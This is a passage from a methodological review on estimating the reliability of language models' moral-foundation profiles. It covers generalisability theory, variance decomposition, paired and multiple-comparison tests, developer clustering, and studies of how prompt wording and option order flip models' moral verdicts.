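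To use even fewer calls, the researcher can write 16 instructions, pair each with one item in every foundation, and use the same pairs for all the models. The 16 ratings then contain 16 values of every error effect, so the error is 0.56/16 = 0.035, and G is 0.53 from 16 calls per foundation. However, this design cannot separate the effects of items from those of wordings, so the researcher has to run a fuller design first to learn how large each one is. In generalisability theory, the fuller design is called a G-study, and the planning that follows from it is called a D-study, for "decision".

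### What a study with one wording cannot find

The low G for the single-wording design would not be visible to a researcher who had run only that design. With one wording, every MFP effect looks like part of the profile, and every MIP effect looks like part of a model's reaction to an act. The estimated profile variance would be 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, the estimated MI variance 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, and the coefficient

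$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.30/16 + 0.20/160} = 0.83$$

A researcher who only compared the ten runs with each other would get an even higher reliability, 0.99. All three figures are correct, but they measure reliability under different conditions. The researcher would almost certainly find the same profile by repeating the study exactly, and would mostly find it again with other vignettes under the same instruction. The profile would largely disappear under a new instruction, where the coefficient is 0.33.

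*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) argues that when one model grades texts under one prompt, there is no separate variance component for the model, so no statistic computed from its verdicts can isolate its errors. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against a ten-element checklist. A common reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for a fully correct set of verdicts, even though 4.7 per cent of the model's verdicts were wrong.

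### Relation to the intraclass correlation

Many researchers report an intraclass correlation instead of G. In its simplest form, it is the share of variance that lies between the things being measured:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V(\text{between})}{V(\text{between}) + V(\text{within})}$$

In the intraclass correlation for an average of $n$ measurements, $V(\text{within})$ is divided by $n$. The generalizability coefficient, G, is the same ratio with the error split into parts that have different divisors. The two are identical when there is only one kind of error, as when someone scores ten models on a single vignette, with one wording and five runs each.

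Splitting the error can show whether a study needs more repetitions, more models or both, which one intraclass correlation cannot show. For this reason, *The Dice Roll Method*, a 2026 protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, dropped intraclass correlations in favour of generalisability theory. The intraclass correlations in an earlier version of the protocol also did not reproduce.

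Versions of the intraclass correlation differ mainly in which errors they count, and the same distinction applies to G. A coefficient for relative decisions counts only errors that would change the order of the things being measured, while one for absolute decisions also counts errors that shift everything together. When Boustanifar and Mansouri averaged their seven models' scores, ten of the 13 measures reached 0.80 for the ranking of the calls, but only five did for the level of the scores. The G for a moral profile is relative. It can support the claim that one model weights loyalty more than another does, but not that a model's loyalty score is 2.6, because another set of vignettes could move every model's score up or down.

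### Estimating the components

An MF effect can't be observed directly, so its variance has to be estimated. In a balanced design, where every model answers every item in every wording the same number of times, the classical method is to compute a mean square for each effect and then solve a set of simple equations for the variances.

A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary. For runs, each deviation is the difference between a rating and the average rating across its identical runs. For MF, the deviations are the entries in the models' profiles across foundations, calculated as in the table of models A, B and C. The researcher squares each entry, multiplies it by the number of ratings it is based on, adds up the results, and divides by (number of models − 1) × (number of foundations − 1).

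Every mean square except the one for runs contains several kinds of variance, because the errors leak upwards into the averages. The researcher subtracts them step by step, starting from the bottom. With the components from the example, and 16 items, ten wordings and two runs, the mean squares would on average be these:

| Effect | Mean square | Variance component |
|---|---|---|
| run | 0.20 | 0.20 |
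| MIP | 0.40 | (0.40 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.10 |
| MFP | 2.32 | (2.32 − 0.40) / 32 = 0.06 |
| MI | 4.40 | (4.40 − 0.40) / 20 = 0.20 |
| MF | 19.12 | (19.12 − 4.40 − 2.32 + 0.40) / 320 = 0.04 |

Each divisor is the number of ratings that share one value of the effect. For example, 32 ratings (16 items times two runs) share each MFP value. In the last row, the researcher subtracts the mean squares for MI and MFP and adds back the one for MIP, because both of the others contain it and it would otherwise be subtracted twice. Separating MIP from chance requires at least two runs, but a later study that uses one run per call needs only the sum of the two.

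Refusals leave gaps in the table of ratings, so the design is no longer balanced. Most researchers then use restricted maximum likelihood, which finds the variances that make the observed ratings most probable, after allowing for the fact that the averages were estimated from the same data. This method can handle missing ratings only if they resemble what the rest of the data would predict, which may not be true of refusals. The main alternative is a Bayesian multilevel model, which combines the data with a prior guess about each variance and returns a range of plausible values. With five language models in the study, the prior guess about V(MF) can affect its estimate considerably.

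The subtraction can also give a negative number, although a variance cannot be negative. This often happens when the true variance is near zero. Researchers usually set the estimate to zero and report having done so. This zero means only that the study could not detect differences between profiles, which does not show that there are none.

Researchers usually get an interval around G by resampling. They draw a new data set at random from the old one and repeat the analysis, perhaps 2,000 times, as the brand audit did. They have to resample whole units, such as items, because answers to the same item are not independent. Zhu's 180 usable answers came from 13 questions, so Zhu resampled the questions. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates new ratings from the estimated components, works better when there are only three wordings to resample.

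### The value to expect when the profiles are identical

Even if every model in a study had the same profile, the observed profiles would differ because each contains its own errors. In the example with 16 items, one wording and ten runs, the observed variance is 0.12 and the true variance is 0.04, so the standard deviation between models appears to be about 0.35 points when it is really 0.20. Multiplying each observed departure by G (here 1/3) corrects for this. If a model appears 0.6 points more concerned with loyalty than its severity predicts, the best estimate of the true difference is only 0.2 points.

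The estimate of V(MF) already allows for this inflation on average, but in a single study it can still be too high by chance. To find out how large G can become by chance, the researcher simulates a thousand data sets with V(MF) set to zero, all the other components at their estimated values, and the same number of models, items, wordings and runs as the real study. Analysing each one in the same way as the real data, including setting negative estimates to zero, gives the range of G that arises when profiles do not differ. If the real G lies inside that range, the study has not shown that the models' profiles differ. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) made a similar comparison for AI preferences, but its simulated data removed the effect of the questionnaire and kept the differences between models.

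In simple cases, researchers can calculate how large an estimated G noise alone would produce. With five models, six foundations and normally distributed effects, the estimate exceeds about 0.36 in one study in twenty even when all five profiles are identical. With 21 models, the number Kirgis tested, this one-in-twenty threshold falls to about 0.20. Both thresholds apply when the study has enough items and wordings to estimate the error well.

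The number of models also limits how precisely a study can estimate G when the profiles differ. In the example, the true G for 16 items, ten wordings and two runs is 0.67. If a study of five models estimated G at exactly 0.67, its 95 per cent interval would still run from about 0.44 to 0.84. More calls to the same five models would barely narrow this interval, but with 21 models it would run from about 0.57 to 0.75.

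### An applied decomposition

The most complete application of this method to language models so far is Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (April 2026). None of its four tasks measures a moral profile. In the closest, models judge whether other models' replies about subjects such as hate speech and self-harm are safe. The two political tasks are rating ideology and deciding whether texts about state institutions favour one country over another. The fourth task uses multiple-choice exam questions.

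For the safety task, Messing took 36 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard from a public safety test and collected replies from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. After three refusals, 141 replies remained. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged every reply eight times under each combination of five wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 calls cost about 12 dollars.

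The interaction between judge and reply, which corresponds to MI, was the largest component, at 44 per cent of the variance. The judges largely agreed on how many replies were safe but disagreed on which ones. Wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5 per cent. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49 per cent compared with using one judge and one wording once, but required nine times as many judgements. The full set of five wordings and eight runs cut it by only another 3 per cent and required 120 times as many judgements as the single-judge baseline.

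GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were already old, so Messing repeated the judging on 24 replies with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The interaction between judge and reply accounted for 61 per cent of the variance, compared with 24 per cent for the original judges on the same replies. In this small sample, the stronger models disagreed more about individual replies.

Like a moral questionnaire, the exam questions measure the models themselves. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 each answered 200 questions, again under five wordings and three temperatures with eight runs. Differences between the models' overall scores made up 0.5 per cent of the variance, and differences in which questions each model got right made up 21 per cent. If moral ratings followed the same pattern, a small set of vignettes would be a poor basis for comparing models.

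Neither result shows whether the models have moral profiles. Messing's decomposition has no separate component for the interaction between model and category, which would correspond to MF. If a judge were consistently lenient about hate speech and strict about self-harm, the decomposition would count that pattern as part of the interaction between judge and reply. Researchers would have to add a model-by-category component to study moral profiles with this method.

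Wording mattered far less in these tasks than in the invented example above, where it caused most of the error. The example may therefore not be typical, which is a reason to measure the components before paying for a full study. Messing found that this can be done cheaply. In the ideology task, models scored texts on a five-point scale and by choosing between pairs. A pilot with 4,050 calls for each method cost 16 dollars in total and gave the same ranking of the main components by size as a full study with 54,000 calls for each, although it underestimated the total error of the five-point ratings by about a quarter.

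Ignoring even a modest wording effect can make a large study's intervals too narrow. In one of Messing's simulations, the usual 95 per cent interval, computed from a single wording, judge and temperature, contained the true value 42 per cent of the time with 20 items and 7 per cent of the time with 2,000. Adding items narrowed the interval but did not remove the shift caused by the choice of wording, judge and temperature.

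### Assumptions that moral profiles strain

Generalisability theory was developed for studying people, whom researchers can sample by the hundred. A study of moral judgements in models usually covers about a dozen that were popular at the time. Messing therefore treats the models as a fixed set and only the items and wordings as samples from larger populations. V(MF) then describes how much these particular models differ and can't be generalised to models released later.

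The models are also related to one another. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate the quality of teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more with each other than with those of trained human observers. When they decomposed the gap between the ratings and how much the pupils had learned, the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15 per cent of it. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models share errors because they learned from similar text. If this applies to moral judgement, 16 models provide less information than 16 independent models would, and an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. Resampling developers instead of models would help, but few studies include enough developers.

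G also depends on which other models are in the study. Zhu simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.7 per cent and changed only the spread in quality of the answers it marked. The reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Similarly, adding one model with unusual judgements to a study raises V(MF), and G with it, even though the measurements are no more precise. A study of four near-identical models could have a low G despite very precise measurements. The size of the error in points on the scale is therefore also worth reporting. In the example, the error is 0.28 points with one wording and ten runs, and 0.14 with ten wordings and one run.

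Because rating scales have ends, they can create false differences between moral profiles. Suppose two models both judge the care violations to be one point worse than the loyalty violations. The lenient model rates them 3.5 and 2.5. The severe model would add a point to each, but the scale stops at 4, so its scores are 4.0 and 3.5. Its gap has shrunk from 1 point to 0.5, and the analysis will show that it gives relatively more weight to loyalty. Statistical models built for ordered categories reduce this problem, but they also change the size of the variance components. In Messing's safety task, the judges rated 94 per cent of replies safe, and switching from ordinary percentages to a logistic scale raised the interaction between judge and reply from 44 to 87 per cent of the variance. The interaction was the largest component on both scales, but its share depends on the scale as well as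 on the judges.

The formula also uses the same run variance for every model, although some models vary more between runs than others. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found almost four times as much entropy in DeepSeek V3's repeated verdicts as in GPT-4.1's. G is therefore an average that is too low for the steady models and too high for the erratic ones.

The most fragile assumption is that all the wordings mean the same thing. Messing requires them to have the same task, the same answer format and the same setting for whether the model reasons before it answers, so that they differ only in vocabulary and sentence structure. If a researcher includes "answer as a strict judge would" among the wordings, V(MFP) will grow and G will fall, but only because the models followed a different instruction.

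Paraphrases can also be too similar. Claude wrote Messing's, and they were probably more alike than instructions written by different researchers would be, so Messing describes the estimated effect of wording as a lower bound. The effect may be larger in moral dilemmas. Lin reports that changing "Respond with one word only." to "Can you respond with one word only?" altered some GPT models' judgements, although both sentences ask for the same thing.

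## Testing whether two models or two developers differ

Variance components describe a whole set of models. A significance test can help to answer narrower questions, such as whether two particular models differ or whether one company's models score unusually low on loyalty. The test is only valid if the analyst treats the right units as independent observations.

### Subtracting one model's ratings from another's

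Most models roughly agree on which disloyal acts are worse than others. If models A and B both rate treason 4 and office gossip 1, the spread between those ratings adds to the uncertainty around each model's average but doesn't show which model is harsher. Subtracting B's rating from A's on every item removes this shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing these paired differences whenever two models have answered the same questions.

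Suppose that A and B each rate 16 loyalty vignettes ten times, and the researcher averages the ten runs for each vignette. (The numbers are invented.) The 16 differences have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.60, so the standard error of the mean difference is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{0.60}{\sqrt{16}} = 0.15$$

With only 16 differences, a 95 per cent interval extends 2.13 standard errors on either side of the mean, from −0.02 to 0.62. This interval just includes zero, so A and B may be equally harsh. Miller's formula uses 1.96 instead of 2.13, which is fine for a test with hundreds of questions. Here it would give an interval from 0.01 to 0.59, and the difference would count as significant.

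Other ways of analysing the same ratings give very different intervals. The table uses the standard deviations assumed in earlier examples, which are 0.8 for each model's vignette averages and 0.59 for identical runs.

| Method | Standard error | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paired differences over 16 vignettes | 0.15 | −0.02 to 0.62 |
| Two separate averages, ignoring the pairing | 0.28 | −0.28 to 0.88 |
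| Every run counted as a separate observation | 0.08 | 0.14 to 0.46 |
| Variation between runs only | 0.07 | 0.17 to 0.43 |

Counting every run as a separate observation is a mistake, because ten answers to one vignette provide little information about how the model would judge other disloyal acts. The interval based only on variation between runs is valid, but only for these 16 vignettes. A researcher could report that A rates these acts more harshly than B, but the study has not shown that A judges disloyalty more harshly in general.

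"In general" also needs a definition. Miller treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary collection, and the paired interval describes the average difference over that collection. For the Moral Foundations Vignettes, the collection would be all the one-sentence disloyal acts that Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues might have written for *Moral foundations vignettes* (2015). Nobody drew the actual vignettes at random, so even generalising to that collection rests on an assumption. The interval doesn't cover a differently worded instruction or disloyalty that emerges over a long conversation.

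More vignettes would help if they are distinct. With a true difference of 0.30, a researcher needs about 34 distinct vignettes for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. Ten paraphrases of one story don't count as ten vignettes. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test tripled after accounting for the many questions that shared a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, keeping all versions of each question together.

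A significant difference on loyalty may only mean that A is harsher than B about everything. To test whether A gives loyalty more weight, the researcher has to check that the gap on loyalty is larger than the gap on another concern, such as care. If the 16 care vignettes are equally noisy, this comparison has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.21$, and the two gaps must differ by about 0.43 points for the difference to be significant. Differences in profile are therefore harder to establish than differences in raw scores.

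### Over a thousand comparisons

With 21 models there are 210 pairs, and testing each pair on six foundations makes 1,260 tests. If no two models differed, about 63 of these tests would still be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. These false positives would also cluster, because a model that by chance gave a few low loyalty ratings would look different from many of the other 20 models at once, which is easy to mistake for a real difference.

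The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. For 1,260 tests on 16 vignettes each, the difference between two models would have to reach about 5.7 standard errors, or 0.86 points in the example. Few real differences are that large, so the corrected tests would miss many of them. Holm's version is slightly less strict, because it relaxes the threshold each time a test passes.

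*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated 2,000 studies of four models with identical true scores. At least one difference was significant in 19 per cent of the studies without correction, and in 4 per cent with Bonferroni correction. The paper also compared six small open models using their real answers to 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. One of those three narrowly missed the significance threshold under a second, equally defensible analysis.

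Mandujano Reyes recommends first using a single test to check whether the models differ at all, and comparing pairs only if they do. For moral profiles, this means testing whether the variance of the profiles exceeds the variance in the simulation with identical profiles. If it does, a researcher can test the few pairs chosen in advance and needs to correct for multiple comparisons only across those pairs.

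### Models from one developer

A claim about developers needs a different kind of replication. OpenAI's models probably share training text, methods and guidelines, and a new model may start from an older one, so six OpenAI models with low loyalty scores are not six independent observations. In an extreme case from a 2026 study of cultural values, two models from the Russian company Yandex, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers to all 214 vignettes they answered, so counting them separately would count one model twice.

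A nested model splits each model's departure from the overall average into a part common to its developer and a part of its own. The differences between developers then have to stand out against the differences among models from the same developer. Suppose six models from one company average 0.25 points lower on loyalty than four models from another, and models within a company have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is

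$$0.20 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{4}} = 0.13$$

and the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from −0.05 to 0.55. Only more models could narrow it much. A thousand extra vignettes would pin down how these ten models differ, but would say little about the next model from either company.

Permuting the developer labels tests the same question with fewer assumptions. The researcher first measures how much more alike models from the same developer are than models from different developers. The researcher then shuffles the developer names among the models thousands of times, keeping the number of models per developer fixed, and repeats the measurement after each shuffle. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real labels do, chance is a poor explanation. The method works with any measure of resemblance, but it cannot make up for a very small sample. With two models from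 each of two developers, there are only three ways to pair the models, so the p-value cannot be lower than one in three.

Neither method identifies the cause of a developer effect. A style of answering shared by a developer's models, or a difference in how the researcher scored the models, would also produce a statistically real effect.

### Low loyalty ratings in 21 models

Kirgis published the main comparison of developers by moral foundation in November 2025. It covers six models from OpenAI, four each from Anthropic and Google, three from Meta, and two each from DeepSeek and xAI. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Newer models have since replaced them. Each model rated 116 of the Clifford vignettes, and Kirgis compared the ratings with the averages from the original American survey.

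The models generally ranked the foundations' vignettes much as people did. They differed most from people on loyalty, where they were more lenient, and OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings. On average, the models were also more lenient than people about authority and sanctity, and harsher about care, fairness and liberty. This is a liberal pattern in American politics. Most developers' models rated the merely odd acts close to 0, but xAI's and Meta's rated them at least as harshly as people did.

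Kirgis then used rank correlations between foundation scores to check whether the foundations are related in models as they are in people. Loyalty, authority and sanctity correlated most strongly, as the theory predicts for the binding foundations. Care and fairness did not correlate strongly with each other, although the theory groups them too, and care correlated strongly with sanctity and authority. Kirgis suspects this is because all developers train their models to avoid toxic output, whatever else they value. A simpler explanation for some of this is that models differ in overall severity, since a model that is harsh about everything raises every correlation. With 21 independent models, a rank correlation of about 0.44 would be significant, but models from six developers are not 21 independent observations. With six developer averages, the correlation would have to reach 0.89.

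A principal components analysis then treated each model's ratings as a point in a space with one dimension per vignette and found the directions in which the points spread out most. When plotted along the first two directions, models from the same developer tended to be close together, and OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo formed a separate group. Loyalty contributed most to the first direction. The second separated models that put more weight on sanctity from those that put more on fairness and liberty. Recent, capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were far from the human average, while models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, along with smaller or older models, were closer. The appendix describes 16 sets of responses to 100 questions, which does not match the 21 models and 116 vignettes, so it is unclear exactly what the plot contains.

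Kirgis also analysed the one-sentence justifications that models gave after their ratings. The method places words in a mathematical space according to how people use them, and draws a line for each moral foundation from its vices to its virtues (from "betrayal" to "loyalty", for instance). A justification scores high if its words lie far along that line in either direction. xAI's models used less language about care and fairness than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which fits the ratings xAI's models gave. This only weakly corroborates the ratings, because a model that has just rated an act "not too wrong" will naturally write a justification to match.

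### How much of the pattern belongs to the developers

Kirgis used a single prompt template and did not decompose the variance, so there is no generalisability coefficient for these profiles. If that template made OpenAI's models more lenient about disloyalty, the effect would look like a trait of the models themselves. Kirgis also did not test the clustering against shuffled developer labels. That test would need no new queries, but 15 of the 32 same-developer pairs are pairs of OpenAI models, so the result would largely reflect OpenAI.

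The scoring method also differed between developers. Kirgis used the unadjusted sum over the three most probable tokens for xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, and the average of ten answers for all the others. The unadjusted sum can be too low but never too high, so it could contribute to OpenAI's low loyalty ratings. It could also lower loyalty ratings more than care ratings if the models were less certain about disloyal acts. The size of the bias is unknown because Kirgis does not report how much probability lay outside the top three tokens.

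The scoring formula probably doesn't fully explain why OpenAI's models group together. Kirgis scored xAI's models with the same formula, and they ended up near Meta's and DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5 Turbo, also a non-reasoning OpenAI model, falls outside the OpenAI group. The group also apparently includes o3-mini, a reasoning model whose score comes from sampled answers. So the grouping of OpenAI's models looks more trustworthy than the exact size of their gap on loyalty.

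The evidence that models move further from average human ratings as they become more capable is weaker. Kirgis attributes the trend to "almost all" developers in one passage and to every developer in others. If each of six developers' models were equally likely to move towards or away from the human average, at least five developers' models would move away 11 per cent of the time, and all six less than 2 per cent of the time. Kirgis had predicted the direction, which counts in favour of the finding. But size, release date and training methods all changed together, and DeepSeek and xAI contributed only two models each. The trend may also result from models answering more consistently. The average of many people's ratings is often a fraction such as 2.4, and a model that always answers 2 or always answers 3 will be further from it than one whose answers vary between the two.

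Kirgis calls the findings "provocative, but preliminary" and regards the small number of responses and questions as the greatest threat to them. The human ratings also come from only one sample, and the study can't show which stage of training produced the differences. Kirgis offers another explanation for the loyalty result. Loyalty often conflicts with honesty, and developers deliberately train models to be honest, so a model might excuse a disloyal act because it was honest. A researcher could test this by comparing loyalty vignettes in which the disloyal person tells an uncomfortable truth with others in which honesty plays no part.

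### Comparisons with American liberals and conservatives

The liberal pattern doesn't appear in every comparison with people. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate, on a six-point scale, how much they agreed with moral statements from the 2009 study by Graham, Haidt and Nosek. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and an uncensored version of the open model Vicuna. The researchers pooled the four models' answers and compared them with those of the 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives in the 2009 data.

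With no role assigned, the models agreed with the statements more than both groups did on all five foundations. This may only reflect a tendency to agree. The last two columns of the table therefore show each gap minus the average gap, which removes any such tendency that affects all the foundations equally.

| Foundation | Models minus liberals | Models minus conservatives | Liberals, average gap removed | Conservatives, average gap removed |
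|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 | −0.71 | +0.03 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 | −0.59 | +0.27 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 | +0.41 | −0.22 |
| Sanctity | 1.70 | 0.65 | +0.81 | −0.04 |

After this adjustment, which is not part of the published analysis, the pooled profile is close to that of the conservatives. This fits the study's finding that telling the models to answer as a conservative changed their default answers significantly only on fairness. Telling them to answer as a liberal substantially lowered their scores on loyalty, authority and sanctity.

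Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also wrote 14 biographies for each political side, using traits that American surveys associate with that side. One describes a struggling Protestant shop owner in Iowa. Models playing the conservative characters scored about 1.4 points higher than real conservatives on both authority and sanctity. Relative to the spread of the answers, these were the largest gaps between models and people in the study. The researchers interpret this as stereotyping.

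We can't tell from these results whether the models differ. Their default answers varied, but the researchers say they lack robust statistics on this and that pooling may have hidden real differences. Their significance tests compare the answers of four models with those of hundreds of people, as if each answer came from a separate respondent. They also report that some models, especially Vicuna, varied little between answers, so repeated answers added less information than answers from separate respondents would have. One or two of the four models could account for most of the pooled profile's conservative shape.

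### Ranking models on a second set of items

Ranking the models again on a different set of vignettes directly tests whether the differences between them persist beyond the first set. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues did this in September 2026, in *GYROval*, for cultural values, which overlap with the moral foundations but are not the same. They scored models on two axes, one running from sacred to secular values and the other from obedience to emancipation, meaning personal autonomy, choice, equality and having a say. Each of the 224 items describes a situation with two defensible options. A model's score on an axis is how often it picks the secular or emancipative option.

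The researchers tested twenty models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Russian models. Each model answered every item 30 or 50 times at temperature 0. Since the answers hardly varied, the researchers averaged them and treated the vignette as the unit of analysis. Counting the 30 runs as separate observations would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

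The items cover seven themes, such as family and work, with 16 items per theme on each axis. Didenko and colleagues ranked the models separately within each theme and used Kendall's W to measure agreement between the seven rankings, not between the models themselves. W is 1 if every theme puts the models in the same order, and it averages 0.14 if the seven rankings are unrelated. It was 0.65 for emancipation and 0.50 for secular values, so the differences between models were clearly more than chance. The same comparison across the four roles in the items, such as giving advice or judging someone else's behaviour, gave 0.74 and 0.51, against 0.25 by chance.

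Even so, the rankings from any two themes correlated at only 0.59 on average for emancipation and 0.41 for secular values. To see how much of the shortfall came from using different items, the researchers shuffled matching items between themes. This gave the correlations expected if theme made no difference, which were 0.69 and 0.44. So two sets of 16 vignettes ranked these models quite differently even when theme played no part. A loyalty score based on 16 vignettes could easily have the same problem.

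The top and bottom of the ranking were steadier than the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second on both axes in all four roles, while T-Lite, a small Russian model, ranged from 4th to 19th on emancipation. The researchers advise against interpreting small differences in rank among the middle models.

The researchers also put intervals around W by resampling the vignettes 2,000 times. For emancipation across themes, the interval ran from 0.45 to 0.63, which excludes the measured value of 0.65. Resampling adds noise to every model's score, which makes the rankings agree less. They therefore treat the lower end as informative and the upper end as unreliable. Bootstrapping a ranking of moral profiles should produce the same distortion.

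The study used a single prompt template with a flaw that could create false differences between models. The order of the answer options never changed in the main study, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 91.5 per cent of the items whose options the researchers could classify automatically. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative in every theme and role. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the surviving records do not show how many items or models it covered.

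The published scores allow a rough check on whether models from the same developer resemble each other. Six developers contributed at least two models with different answers. In one such pair from each developer, the models differ by an average of about 0.05 across the four roles in how often they choose the second option, compared with 0.09 for models from different developers. This agrees with Kirgis's finding that models cluster by developer, but six pairs are very few, and the models within a pair might share a preference for the second option.

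The studies differ on what sets a particular developer apart. In Kirgis's data, OpenAI's models are the most lenient about disloyalty, which might suggest that their judgements favour individual freedom over duty to the group. In the newer study, GPT-5 was among the five least emancipative models in every role. The instruments measure different things and the models belong to different generations, so the results could both be correct, but they do not confirm each other.

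## How wording, answer format and instructions change moral verdicts

Kirgis used only one prompt template, as did Didenko and colleagues, so we cannot tell from their results whether the same differences between models would appear with another template. Other researchers have kept the dilemma the same and changed the prompt. Their flip rates (the share of verdicts that change) range from 6 to 97 per cent, partly because they made very different changes to the prompt.

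### Which changes should leave a verdict alone

Some changes to a prompt have no bearing on the moral question, such as reversing the order of two answer options, relabelling them, changing the punctuation, moving an instruction or adding a sentence about the weather. Verdicts that flip after such a change are unreliable. Lin calls consistency across equivalent prompts "parallel-forms reliability", the property that lets a school use two versions of one exam.

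Other changes add evidence. A narrator who adds "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is reporting the opinion of people who may know him well, and one who adds "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is admitting a habit. A careful human judge might blame either narrator more. A model that flips its verdict after such a sentence could be responding sensibly to evidence, deferring too much to other people, or varying by chance, and the flip rate alone does not show which.

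Some apparent paraphrases change the question. Someone can consistently answer no to "Should I pull the lever?" and yes to "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", because the first is a request for advice and the second is about whether the act is allowed. Retelling a story in the third person removes the narrator's tone, which readers use to judge sincerity. A changed verdict is therefore clear evidence of unreliability only when the rewording keeps the same question and the same relevant information.

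### Option labels and order in self-driving-car dilemmas

In Takemoto's dilemmas, the brakes of a self-driving car fail and the model chooses which of two groups will die. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, put 50,000 dilemmas of this kind to four open models in 16 forms. Besides the original wording, they used seven variations:

- swapping the labels, so that the first option became "Case 2"
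- swapping the two descriptions
- separating the instruction from the dilemma with vertical bars
- separating them with hash signs
- changing "Respond with one word only." to "Can you respond with one word only?"
- asking which case is better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving"
- forbidding replies that start with "I", to prevent refusals

They ran all eight versions once with the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" and once with "(A)" and "(B)". The table gives the percentage of answers that differed from those to the original prompt, averaged over the variations.

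| Model | Changed, "Case" labels | Changed, letter labels | Same answer in all 16 forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8 | 57.8 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7 | 41.3 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.4 | 25.4 | 12.6 |

A model guessing between two options would change 50 per cent of its answers. Llama 2 changed 97 per cent in one version of the prompt, because it had mostly chosen "Case 1" in the original and always chose "(B)" in the new version. Mistral changed 10 per cent of its answers when the labels were swapped and 78 per cent when the descriptions were swapped. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label. A preference for one position in the list fits better, because a model that favoured a label would also have changed many of its answers when the labels were swapped.

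The study did not measure how often answers changed when the same prompt was repeated, although the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which makes some changes likely. For Llama 3.1 70B, four unrelated changes to the prompt (both separators, the question mark and the ban on "I") each altered between 10.9 and 11.7 per cent of answers. The similar figures suggest that random sampling caused most of these changes. Swapping the descriptions altered 19 per cent of answers and swapping the labels altered 37 per cent, so order probably mattered, but punctuation may not have. Random sampling also lowers the figures in the last column of the table. If a model picked its usual option 94 per cent of the time on every dilemma, two answers would differ 11 per cent of the time, but all 16 answers would agree on only 37 per cent of dilemmas.

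The smallest models also had trouble with the task itself. When the choice was between killing people and sparing them, Llama 2 chose to spare them only 51 per cent of the time with letter labels, so its flips on real dilemmas are poor evidence about moral judgement. Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare them 99 per cent of the time with "Case" labels and 94 per cent with letters.

These results weaken earlier claims that models share human preferences in such dilemmas. Takemoto's software had not balanced which option appeared as Case 1. In dilemmas about the number of lives, Case 1 saved the larger group three times out of four, so a model that always chose Case 1 would have appeared to value saving more lives. After Oh and Demberg balanced the options, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still had preferences on several dimensions, but many differed from those Takemoto had reported. Llama 3.1 70B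 was most consistent in saving more lives and in saving humans over pets, as most people prefer.

Oh and Demberg write that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld". That goes further than their evidence on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tested those two models only on the balanced dilemmas and never with changed labels or punctuation. Lin attributes the reversed preferences to GPT models, but they came from Llama 2 7B.

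### Eleven rewrites of 2,939 Reddit posts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit study, reported in March 2026, also tested how rewriting the posts affected verdicts. Its four models, all since superseded, could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Each model judged the original post three times, and the majority verdict became its reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote every post in eleven ways. Each model judged each version once, and any verdict that differed from its reference counted as a flip. This produced 129,156 judgements.

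Three of the rewrites were surface edits, which removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Six added a persuasion cue, such as an expression of guilt or a remark that the other person always behaves like this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the last two point-of-view shifts. One retold the post in the third person, and the other kept the first person but removed every trace of Reddit.

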